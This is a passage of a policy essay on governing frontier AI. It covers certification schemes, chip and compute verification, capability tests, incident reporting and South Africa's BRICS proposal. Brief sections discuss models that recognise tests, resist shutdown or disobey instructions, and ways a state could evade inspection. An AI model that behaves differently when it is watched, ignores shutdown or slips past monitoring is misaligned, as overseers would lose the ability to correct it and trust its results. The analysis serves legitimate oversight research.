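The latest call comes from Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published in September, argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do the same for AI. In earlier statements from The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson compared the arrival of AI with the start of the nuclear age in 1945 and called for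 binding, globally agreed rules. Üzümcü's experience is relevant because the OPCW has overseen the destruction of great powers' weapons, which the IAEA has never had the authority to require.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an agency, the International AI Organization (IAIO), that would assess governments and leave each government to inspect its own companies. The name is easily confused with the one Erdélyi and Goldsmith use for their proposed agency. To be certified, a state would need laws that met an international minimum and a regulator able to enforce them. The laws could require three kinds of licence.

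- A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to describe the data and hardware in advance, and have the risks evaluated.
- A company that trained large models would need one for itself, and would have to show that its security was good and that it had obeyed earlier rules.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. It would have to account for its chips, report customers who trained frontier models and turn away unlicensed projects.

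Members would enforce the certificates through trade. They would refuse goods made with an uncertified country's AI and stop selling that country advanced chips and AI models. Trager and colleagues argue that international trade law probably allows this, because it lets states restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security.

A state might also have to write these restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to another. Under this rule, punishment would start by default, and a government would need political will to prevent it. The arrangement is still fragile, because one large market could leave and others could follow.

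South Africa makes no frontier AI, so a ban on its AI exports would do it little harm, but losing access to chips would hurt it. Certification need not be expensive for such a country. At a government's request, the IAIO would monitor local companies and help train regulators, while the government would keep the power to punish companies.

National inspection also protects secrets, because IAIO staff would never need to see inside an American or Chinese laboratory and so could not leak its secrets. The IAIO would still need some secret knowledge to write good standards. For example, if a laboratory discovered how to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the 10²⁴ limit would be too high, but if the laboratory told the IAIO, its rivals might learn of the method too. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's rules for handling intelligence from member states, which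 restrict access to a few staff and set penalties for leaks, but they do not expect this to solve the problem fully.

Because of this secrecy, the IAIO would have to trust national regulators. A government that wanted its companies to win could inspect them leniently, and the IAIO would have to detect this from outside. The IAIO would also not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that unpublished rules often apply instead. A state could therefore keep its certificate while a military laboratory did what the standards forbade. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because arms control is slow and companies do most frontier development.

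### What aviation, shipping and banking offer

The plan borrows from three organisations that assess states and leave punishment to others.

| Body | What it assesses | Who acts on the result | What a failing state risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Supervision of airlines and airports | Other states' aviation regulators | Its airlines lose access to foreign airspace |
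| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Compliance with shipping rules | Other states' ports | Ports delay, detain or turn away its ships |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering, and whether they work | Banks and other governments | Foreign payments become slower and costlier |
| IAIO (proposed) | AI laws and the ability to enforce them | Certified states | It loses AI trade and access to chips |

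The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but American regulators can bar a country's airlines from the United States if they decide the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules. Countries that fall short can also get help. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries went there to train officials.

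South Africa knows this kind of pressure from the FATF, which in February 2023 put it on a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The government tightened its laws and worked through 22 required improvements, and the FATF removed it from the list in October 2025. Although the FATF cannot fine anyone, it changed the conduct of a middle power. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) has since suggested the FATF as a model for AI.

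Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures are encouraging, but better engines and radar also made flying safer, and a country can adopt every FATF recommendation without reducing money laundering, which is hard to measure.

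A more basic problem is that AI, unlike aircraft, ships and bank payments, often does not pass through a checkpoint that another state controls. A customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a car part, and anyone can download an open model. Chips are physical goods that cross borders, so the export half of the plan looks much stronger than the import half. The penalty also works best on small countries. The United States can shut out a small country's airlines with little harm to itself, but few countries could shut out American AI without serious harm to themselves.

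Speed is a better argument for modelling the agency on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 1944, fifty-two governments took about a month to negotiate the treaty that created it. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure of an International AI Organization (IAIO) within six months of an AI summit, but no such organisation followed the Bletchley Park summit.

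### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Critics say that AI is unlike nuclear technology because it is software, private companies make it and everyone has a use for it.

The strongest point is that software can be copied. Inspectors could check South Africa's accounts because uranium cannot be copied, so any theft would leave a shortfall. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so comparing inputs and outputs would not reveal the theft. Nuclear accounting still works for the chips that train a model, because each chip can be in only one place at a time, but not for the finished model. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also hardly changes, whereas a compute limit has to keep falling as training methods improve.

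Private ownership of AI is a much weaker objection. Electricity companies own Japan's nuclear power stations, and IAEA inspectors visit them because Japan's agreement covers every plant in the country. The OPCW inspects private chemical firms on the same basis. Companies lead AI development to an unusual degree. Trager and colleagues put American private investment in AI in 2022 at about $47 billion, compared with $3 billion from the US government. But the companies' lead is partly an argument for an agency. According to UN Today, Anthropic decided in 2026, without any government mandate, to keep its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and give access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. An agency could at least check whether such decisions met a common standard.

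A treaty can regulate something that has many ordinary uses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with phosgene. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaty bans its use as a weapon but allows its use in industry, and governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. An AI agency could likewise ignore ordinary users and examine only the largest developers and data centres, as OpenAI proposed. The analogy is imperfect, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. If a dangerous model leaked, thousands of people could run it, each using too little computing power to reach any sensible threshold for inspection.

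A larger difficulty is deciding which states must accept inspection. The NPT does not require inspections of the five states whose nuclear weapons it recognises, and all five have an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. An AI agency that exempted the leading states would miss the most dangerous models, and the United States or China could veto action on any case referred to the Security Council. AI negotiators would do better to copy the chemical weapons treaty, which places the same duties on all members, and the trade penalties used in aviation. The IAEA's declarations, long-lasting records and independent inspectors would still be worth copying.

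The nuclear bargain could still work for most countries, which would accept inspectors in exchange for chips and access to models instead of reactors. South Africa might well agree to this. The United States and China already have the technology, so each would need another reason to admit inspectors. The most likely reason is that its rival would have to admit them too.

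## What could inspectors verify?

With present tools, an agency could count the chips in large data centres, calculate the most training those chips could have done, and test any model a developer handed over. It could not yet prove what the chips had computed, or rule out hidden sites with thousands of chips.

An ideal verification scheme would show one state that another is following the rules while keeping both states' most important secrets safe, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative's main study on this is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Its proposal combines chip registries, satellite images, on-site inspectors, sealed cameras, monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. According to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed, the study examines several possible agreements under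 deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with seven other proposals.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions.

1. Did the developer use its chips as it declared?
2. Did the declared uses follow the rules?
3. Did the same data centres also do undeclared work?
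4. Does anyone have a data centre that the inspectors don't know about?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations under each of the first three questions but only 20% of hidden data centres. A well-informed cheat would then face a 20% risk of being caught. That is too low to deter a secret racer in Version 1 of the payoffs described earlier, where the risk had to exceed 40%.

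### Where advanced chips are

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

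Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites, so a determined agency could locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

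Satellites can find the largest data centres. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records help, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often this method would raise a false alarm.

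*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends a timing check for chips that a state has declared. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives over fibre 4 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips in transit.

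Inspectors who visit a site can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 will reveal at least one missing chip 96% of the time, because 1 − 0.9³⁰ is about 0.96. If only one in a hundred is missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for similar confidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper method, in which owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send selected chips to a nearby embassy.

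Visits are not foolproof. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plot to smuggle chips to China and deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works in addition to reading its labels. They would first use timing checks to flag possible problems, and save visits for suspicious or high-risk sites.

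### How large a training run was

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and what share of that speed the developer used. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If inspectors know that 20,000 of them ran for 60 days, they can calculate a ceiling of about 10²⁶ FLOP without seeing the model. If the developer used 40% of the maximum speed, the true figure was about 4 × 10²⁵.

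If the ceiling is below the legal limit, the run stayed within the limit, provided it used no other site. If the ceiling is above the limit, inspectors have to find out how the developer divided the chips' time, since one data centre may train several models and also serve customers. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this.

The first uses security features inside the chip, which would accept only approved system software and sign a record of each job. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

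Separate devices could instead record a sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors would check whether it matched the declared run. Each side would worry that the other had built a spying tool into the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record this traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still need a reliable way to interpret the recordings.

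Inspectors could also choose random stretches of the training run, repeat them on a computer that their side supplied and guarded, and check whether the results roughly matched. The developer's side would control what information left the room, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Power meters would show whether the declared work accounted for what the chips had done.

| Method | What it shows | Access needed | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
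|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | None | In use | Low |
| Timing checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Software on the chip and servers nearby | Prototype | Low |
| Site visits | Which chips are present | Entry to the building | In use | Moderate, as inspectors see the equipment |
| Chip security features | What each chip ran | Chips that both sides trust | Partly built, but not secure enough | Low if secure, very high if not |
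| Traffic recorders | Whether data flows fit the declared run | Devices attached to servers | Research | High unless both sides can vet the devices |
| Repeated training and power meters | Whether the declared run is genuine and complete | Model, data, code and meters | Research | High unless the guarded computer is secure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Protected contact with staff | Usable now | Depends on what staff may disclose |

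Baker and colleagues think each technical method could eventually support a complete inspection system. But until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around all three. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government.

Inspectors can check a shutdown much more easily than a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors could cut the power to every chip in a monitored building and keep confirming that it was off. MIRI's draft treaty would gain only part of this advantage because it lets people keep using existing models, so many chips would stay on.

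### Why compute limits go out of date

Even if inspectors could measure training compute perfectly, they could infer less from it each year about what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 38 tests to put models on a single scale of ability. It then fits the formula C = k log F + b, where C is ability, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps and b represents the quality of the training methods. It found that k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

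The table applies three rates to a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The slowest is the one MIRI assumed in its draft treaty.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because they could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models. They also assume that better methods help small and large runs equally. Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help large runs more, so a single yearly rate may be misleading.

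Falling compute needs also make violations harder to find. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of maximum speed. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, the same result would take about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. The number would drop below 10,000, roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find, in about eight months. An agency that kept lowering its compute limit to cover the same abilities would soon have to find sites too small for satellites to detect reliably.

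Some leading models are already below the usual limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could still have used more. Koopmanschap and Barten list an outright ban for four proposals, two of which set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would not have stopped most of that year's Claude models.

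AI safety laws in California and New York use a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. At the sixfold annual rate, this tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

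According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it to run experiments and make training data as well as to train models. An agency may therefore learn more from a developer's total stock of chips than from the size of any single training run. Inspectors can use chip counts to decide which developers to examine, but they need another measure to decide which models are dangerous.

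### What a model can do

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Inspectors might, for example, compare how well beginners perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this method. Stricter duties would apply once the model improved beginners' performance by more than an agreed amount.

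In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. These limits would give an earlier warning because developers can measure the loss before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

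In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies that loss is a useful research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses what a model learns in that later stage. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the AI itself performs.

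Tests of finished models also have limits. A model that fails a dangerous task 100 times could still have a 3% chance of success at each attempt, because a model with that success rate would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Anthropic compared four recent Claude models, and the most capable, Fable 5.2, had the best alignment score but also showed the most awareness of being tested, which makes its score weaker evidence than it appears.

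Test designers also struggle to keep up with AI progress. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expected of them. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure. An agency might at least use Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale to detect that progress had sped up. In simulations, the scale usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the speed had not changed.

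Independent evaluators can test only the models they know about and can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best released model, according to 机器之心. A test at release would come too late for a model the company was already using for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies, which should help.

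Even when an independent evaluator gets wide access to a company, the public may learn little from it. Anthropic gave METR, an independent testing organisation, unusually wide access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. That may satisfy a reader who trusts METR, but a rival government would probably want to see the evidence or send its own evaluator.

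Capability thresholds still require chip monitoring. As Baker and colleagues explain, even a perfect set of tests is no use if inspectors don't know a model exists. Inspectors also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer runs.

### Whether developers reported incidents

An agency can check a reported incident against computer logs, interviews and the victim's own records. Finding incidents that nobody reported is much harder. Hugging Face, an outside victim, had its own evidence of the break-in, but an AI agent that disobeys instructions inside its developer's network may leave records only there.

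Inspectors could roughly estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's list by comparing it with an independent one. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, while victims and whistleblowers identify 10, of which 8 are also on the developer's list. The developer has then reported 80% of the incidents that outsiders know about, which suggests a total of about 25. The true total is probably higher, because a company is more likely to report an incident that outsiders have already noticed.

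Whistleblowers are better at exposing large secret projects than single incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. A project known to 300 people would then have about a 95% chance of coming to light, compared with about 5% for an incident known to five. A government could frighten its staff into silence, but the number of people involved would still matter.

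Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that they will report incidents. An agency could require the same of every frontier developer, along with logs that the developer cannot alter. It would also have to limit the developer's right to remove material, because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to describe an incident cannot show that the company has reported every incident.

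## What has South Africa asked for?

South Africa wants independent scientists to evaluate advanced AI. President Cyril Ramaphosa asked BRICS for this in September 2026, and later that month his UN ambassador called for a commitment to a global framework. The government also wants a share of the technology, which it requested well before it spoke of people losing control of AI. None of these requests is for a joint laboratory to build frontier models.

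### The G20 presidency of 2025

South Africa chaired the G20, a forum of large economies, from December 2024 to November 2025, the first African country to do so. In March 2025, at the announcement of a Microsoft investment in South Africa, Ramaphosa named AI for sustainable development as one of the G20 presidency's priorities, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI for sustainable development priority in South Africa's G20 presidency* (2025). He also welcomed a scheme to train public servants in AI.

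The presidency set up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. That July, Ramaphosa told the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro that the task force gave G20 members a chance to fix weaknesses in international AI governance. But his speech, *Intervention by President Cyril Ramaphosa on Multilateralism, Economic-Financial Affairs and Artificial Intelligence*, was mostly about who would benefit from AI. He said AI could worsen global inequality or help poor countries develop, and that it should serve everyone and "not just a few billionaires", a point he credited to Brazil's President Lula. He did not propose testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what developers could build.

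G20 leaders met in Johannesburg that November. Their declaration supported safe and trustworthy AI under human oversight and welcomed AI for Africa, a voluntary initiative to give the continent more computing power, training and representative data. The declaration did not create a body to test models or require anyone to fund the initiative.

The United States, home to most frontier AI developers, boycotted the Johannesburg summit. It then took over the G20 presidency, and President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. That left BRICS and the UN as the obvious places for South Africa to continue its push for global AI governance.

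### The speech in New Delhi

For the BRICS summit of 12 and 13 September 2026, the Presidency's announced priorities were more trade and investment within BRICS, industrialisation, and money for African infrastructure, according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa pushes for stronger BRICS trade* (2026). AI was not among them, but Ramaphosa raised it on the second day, in a session for BRICS members, partner countries and invited leaders. The official text, *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, covers AI after passages on climate disasters and minerals.

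Ramaphosa began with AI's promise for medicine, education, science and farming. He then asked the other leaders to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems, who were warning of AI that could carry out advanced cyber operations, help make biological weapons, act autonomously, manipulate people, enable mass surveillance and put people out of work. Eventually, people might find such AI difficult to control. He had said little of this in his Rio speech 14 months earlier.

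Ramaphosa named only one developer, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and agreed with him that AI companies should face "formal external checks, audits and government authority". Mzekandaba reported that Amodei had called for slower AI development that same weekend, but Ramaphosa did not ask for a slowdown. He said countries should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly, and that governance should advance as fast as the technology.

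Citing a developer was shrewd, because it is hard to dismiss a demand for audits as hostile to the industry when one of the industry's leaders makes it too. But Amodei is also an interested party, since rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. A government without its own evaluators has to take a developer's word for how dangerous a model is, even if the developer is overstating or understating the danger. This is a good reason to want independent evaluation, but it also means the case for it should not rest on Amodei's warnings.

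Ramaphosa compared AI with aviation, medicines, nuclear power and finance, where outside oversight is normal. Regulators in those industries can refuse permission. For example, South Africa's medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market if the evidence for it is poor. Ramaphosa proposed something weaker, an "international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI". An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to stop its release. In his speech, Ramaphosa endorsed government authority over AI companies but did not say which government or international body should have it.

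### What the mechanism might be

"Mechanism" could mean either a panel that reviews research or a laboratory that tests models. Mzekandaba's article describes the proposal as a panel. A BRICS panel would add little to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which already reviews research and has members from several BRICS countries.

A testing laboratory would be more useful. Channel Africa, the public broadcaster's external service, lists ten BRICS members in *SA calls for independent BRICS mechanism to evaluate AI*: Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of them is a founding member of the international network of government testing institutes. A BRICS laboratory could give these countries their own evidence about the models their citizens use. It could also produce rival testing methods, so that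 a model might pass in one group of countries and fail in the other. The two groups could reduce that risk by testing the same open model and comparing their results, as the network's members already do.

Recruitment should be a bigger obstacle than money, since AI companies pay more. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, which would be £10 million each if split equally among ten BRICS members.

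Access to models is the biggest problem. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a BRICS laboratory could test those without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, and neither offers its services in China, Russia or Iran. They would be unlikely to give unreleased models to a laboratory with staff from those countries. Testers in South Africa or Brazil could buy ordinary access to the released versions, but could not examine the models' internal workings or test the models without safeguards.

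The laboratory would therefore have access to most of China's open models but much less access to American ones. The speech called for the reverse, since the warnings Ramaphosa cited came largely from American developers. The laboratory might still be worth having, because many poorer countries rely on open models, which are cheap and run on local machines. An evaluator chosen by BRICS governments could also tell Beijing about a flaw in a Chinese model more credibly than an American agency could.

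The evaluation would also have to be independent of China, which has more computing power and AI expertise than the rest of BRICS combined. If China supplied most of the money, staff and chips, outsiders would doubt a favourable report on a Chinese model. BRICS could borrow two rules from the UN panel, which limits the number of members from any one country and publishes its findings without asking governments to approve them. The second rule matters more because BRICS decides by consensus, so any member could block a report that needed its approval.

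### What would support it

Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) quotes Ramaphosa as saying that four other measures should back the mechanism: "meaningful human-control principles", mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as capability increases, and simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity for developing economies. He gave no further detail on the first three.

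**Human control.** The phrase "meaningful human control" entered diplomacy in about 2013 through the debate on autonomous weapons, and governments have spent years disagreeing about what it requires. For AI agents, it could mean that a person can see what an agent is doing, limit it and shut it down. An evaluator could test shutdown by telling agents to stop in the middle of a task. To be 95% confident that an agent ignores the order less than once in 1,000 times, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even then, an agent that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.

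BRICS cannot make law, so each member would have to pass its own to make incident reporting mandatory. That law would have to define a "serious" incident and set a deadline for reporting it. California, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A South African law would not automatically have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because the developer was American and the incident happened elsewhere. It could cover such cases if it applied to every company that sells AI in South Africa.

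A treaty on incident reports could be quick to negotiate. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force the following month. It requires a state to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, but doesn't let anyone inspect a reactor. Few states objected to such a modest duty. Nuclear accidents are easier to detect from outside than AI incidents, however. Monitoring stations in Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident, but nobody outside a company has a similar way to detect an AI agent misbehaving on its developer's own network.

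**Stronger safeguards.** Biology laboratories match their precautions to the danger by working at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the organism and what they do with it. South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases has a laboratory at the highest level in Johannesburg. Scientists usually know which virus they will handle, so they can take precautions first, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A similar system for AI would therefore need tests at intervals during training and a rule that developers must pause if a model reaches a level they are not prepared for. BRICS would also have to agree on the levels. Ramaphosa did not propose any or say who would decide whether a model had reached one.

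South Africa has said more about **sovereign AI capacity** than about the other measures. It wants countries in the global South to be able to develop and govern AI themselves, according to Channel Africa's summary. In an earlier speech, reported in SAnews' *South Africa is building a secure and inclusive digital future*, Ramaphosa described sovereignty as the ability to secure data, develop digital capabilities and control the technologies an economy depends on. He said the government was investing in its own cloud infrastructure through the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body.

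The word "simultaneous" makes the proposal a bargain in which developing countries would receive help at the same time as they accept rules. The nuclear treaty similarly offered civilian technology in exchange for inspections. But a body that promotes a technology can become reluctant to criticise it, which is one reason the United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. BRICS could avoid this problem by leaving the investment to the New Development Bank, which its members already own, and giving the evaluators their own budget.

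### What Ramaphosa left open

The proposal did not specify where the mechanism would sit, who would staff it, how it would get access to models or what would happen to a company that refused access. It also did not specify whether the evaluators could examine AI used by armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Ramaphosa had listed mass surveillance among the dangers, but several BRICS governments practise it, so some members would probably want to exclude military, police and intelligence systems.

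A draft charter would not belong in a short speech to heads of government. Leaving the details open gives other countries less reason to object, but it also leaves them with little to agree to. BRICS set up its New Development Bank and its vaccine centre in quite different ways, and an AI body could follow either model. Ramaphosa mentioned both institutions in his speech.

| | New Development Bank | Vaccine Research and Development Centre |
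|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty organisation | Network of national research centres |
| Seat | Shanghai, with a regional office in Johannesburg | None; each member has its own centre |
| Control | Equal votes for the five founders | Cooperation among the national centres |
| From proposal to launch | 2012 to 2015 | 2018 to 2022 |
| What an AI version could do | Hire its own testers and buy its own computers | Compare the results of tests that members run |

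A network would be cheaper and easier to join, but would depend on each government to test honestly. A treaty body could have independent staff and a fixed budget. The bank opened in July 2015, about 40 months after a summit asked ministers to study the idea. At that pace, an AI body proposed in September 2026 would open around January 2030. The vaccine centre, which has the looser network form, took longer than the bank, so choosing a network may not save time.

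BRICS could use the size of its market to put pressure on AI developers. Ramaphosa told the Rio summit that the group's members and partners had nearly half the world's population and over a third of its economic output. Companies would find it difficult to ignore a joint rule requiring them to submit models for evaluation before selling them in those countries. Ramaphosa did not suggest such a rule in the speech, and members that depend on American AI would hesitate to enforce one.

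### Did BRICS adopt any of it?

BRICS leaders had already adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI in Rio, according to their July 2025 declaration. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, wider access to the technology for developing countries, and respect for each state's own laws. That September, foreign ministers repeated their commitment to carrying out the Rio statement, according to a BRICS joint media statement (2025).

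BRICS statements in 2026 kept to the same themes. Foreign ministers meeting in New Delhi in May emphasised AI's benefits for growth and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The New Delhi Declaration, which leaders adopted in September, recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development, according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). The South African technology site ITWeb headlined its story "BRICS leaders call for inclusive access to AI".

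Leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday 12 September, the day before Ramaphosa made his proposal, so it could not have been a response to his speech. South African diplomats could have negotiated the mechanism into the text beforehand, but Xinhua's account of the declaration mentions only AI's opportunities. On the Sunday, SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) still described the mechanism as South Africa's proposal and reported no decision by the other members.

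The declaration did mention another South African idea, an international panel on inequality proposed jointly with Brazil. Leaders took note of the proposal in paragraph 15 of the Chinese text published by Xinhua. Noting a proposal is weaker than welcoming or endorsing it, but it puts the idea on the group's record. The panel had more backing than the AI mechanism, both from Brazil and from a committee led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which had recommended it to the G20 ten months earlier. In accounts of the summit, no other government co-sponsored the AI proposal, although South Africa backed China's own plan for a BRICS AI "ecosystem".

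BRICS supports one part of the proposal, wider access to AI for developing countries, which it already supported before Ramaphosa spoke. Representatives of BRICS parliaments supported it again in October, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). The group has shown no sign yet of accepting independent evaluation and mandatory reports, which would impose duties on members and their companies. China will hold the presidency and host the next leaders' summit in 2027, and it has more AI companies to evaluate than any other member.

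### The request to the UN General Assembly

Nine days after the BRICS speech, South Africa made a broader and vaguer request at the UN. Its ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement committing countries to develop a framework for global AI governance (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). Nkosi referred to "rogue behaviour" by AI systems and noted that technology companies themselves had called for slower development.

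Nkosi was asking for a promise to negotiate. He did not say whether the framework should be a treaty, what duties it should contain or when it should be ready. He made the request in an interview with the government's news agency, which is much less formal than circulating a draft resolution. AI was one item on South Africa's agenda, alongside peace and security, climate change, UN reform, inequality and the choice of the next Secretary-General.

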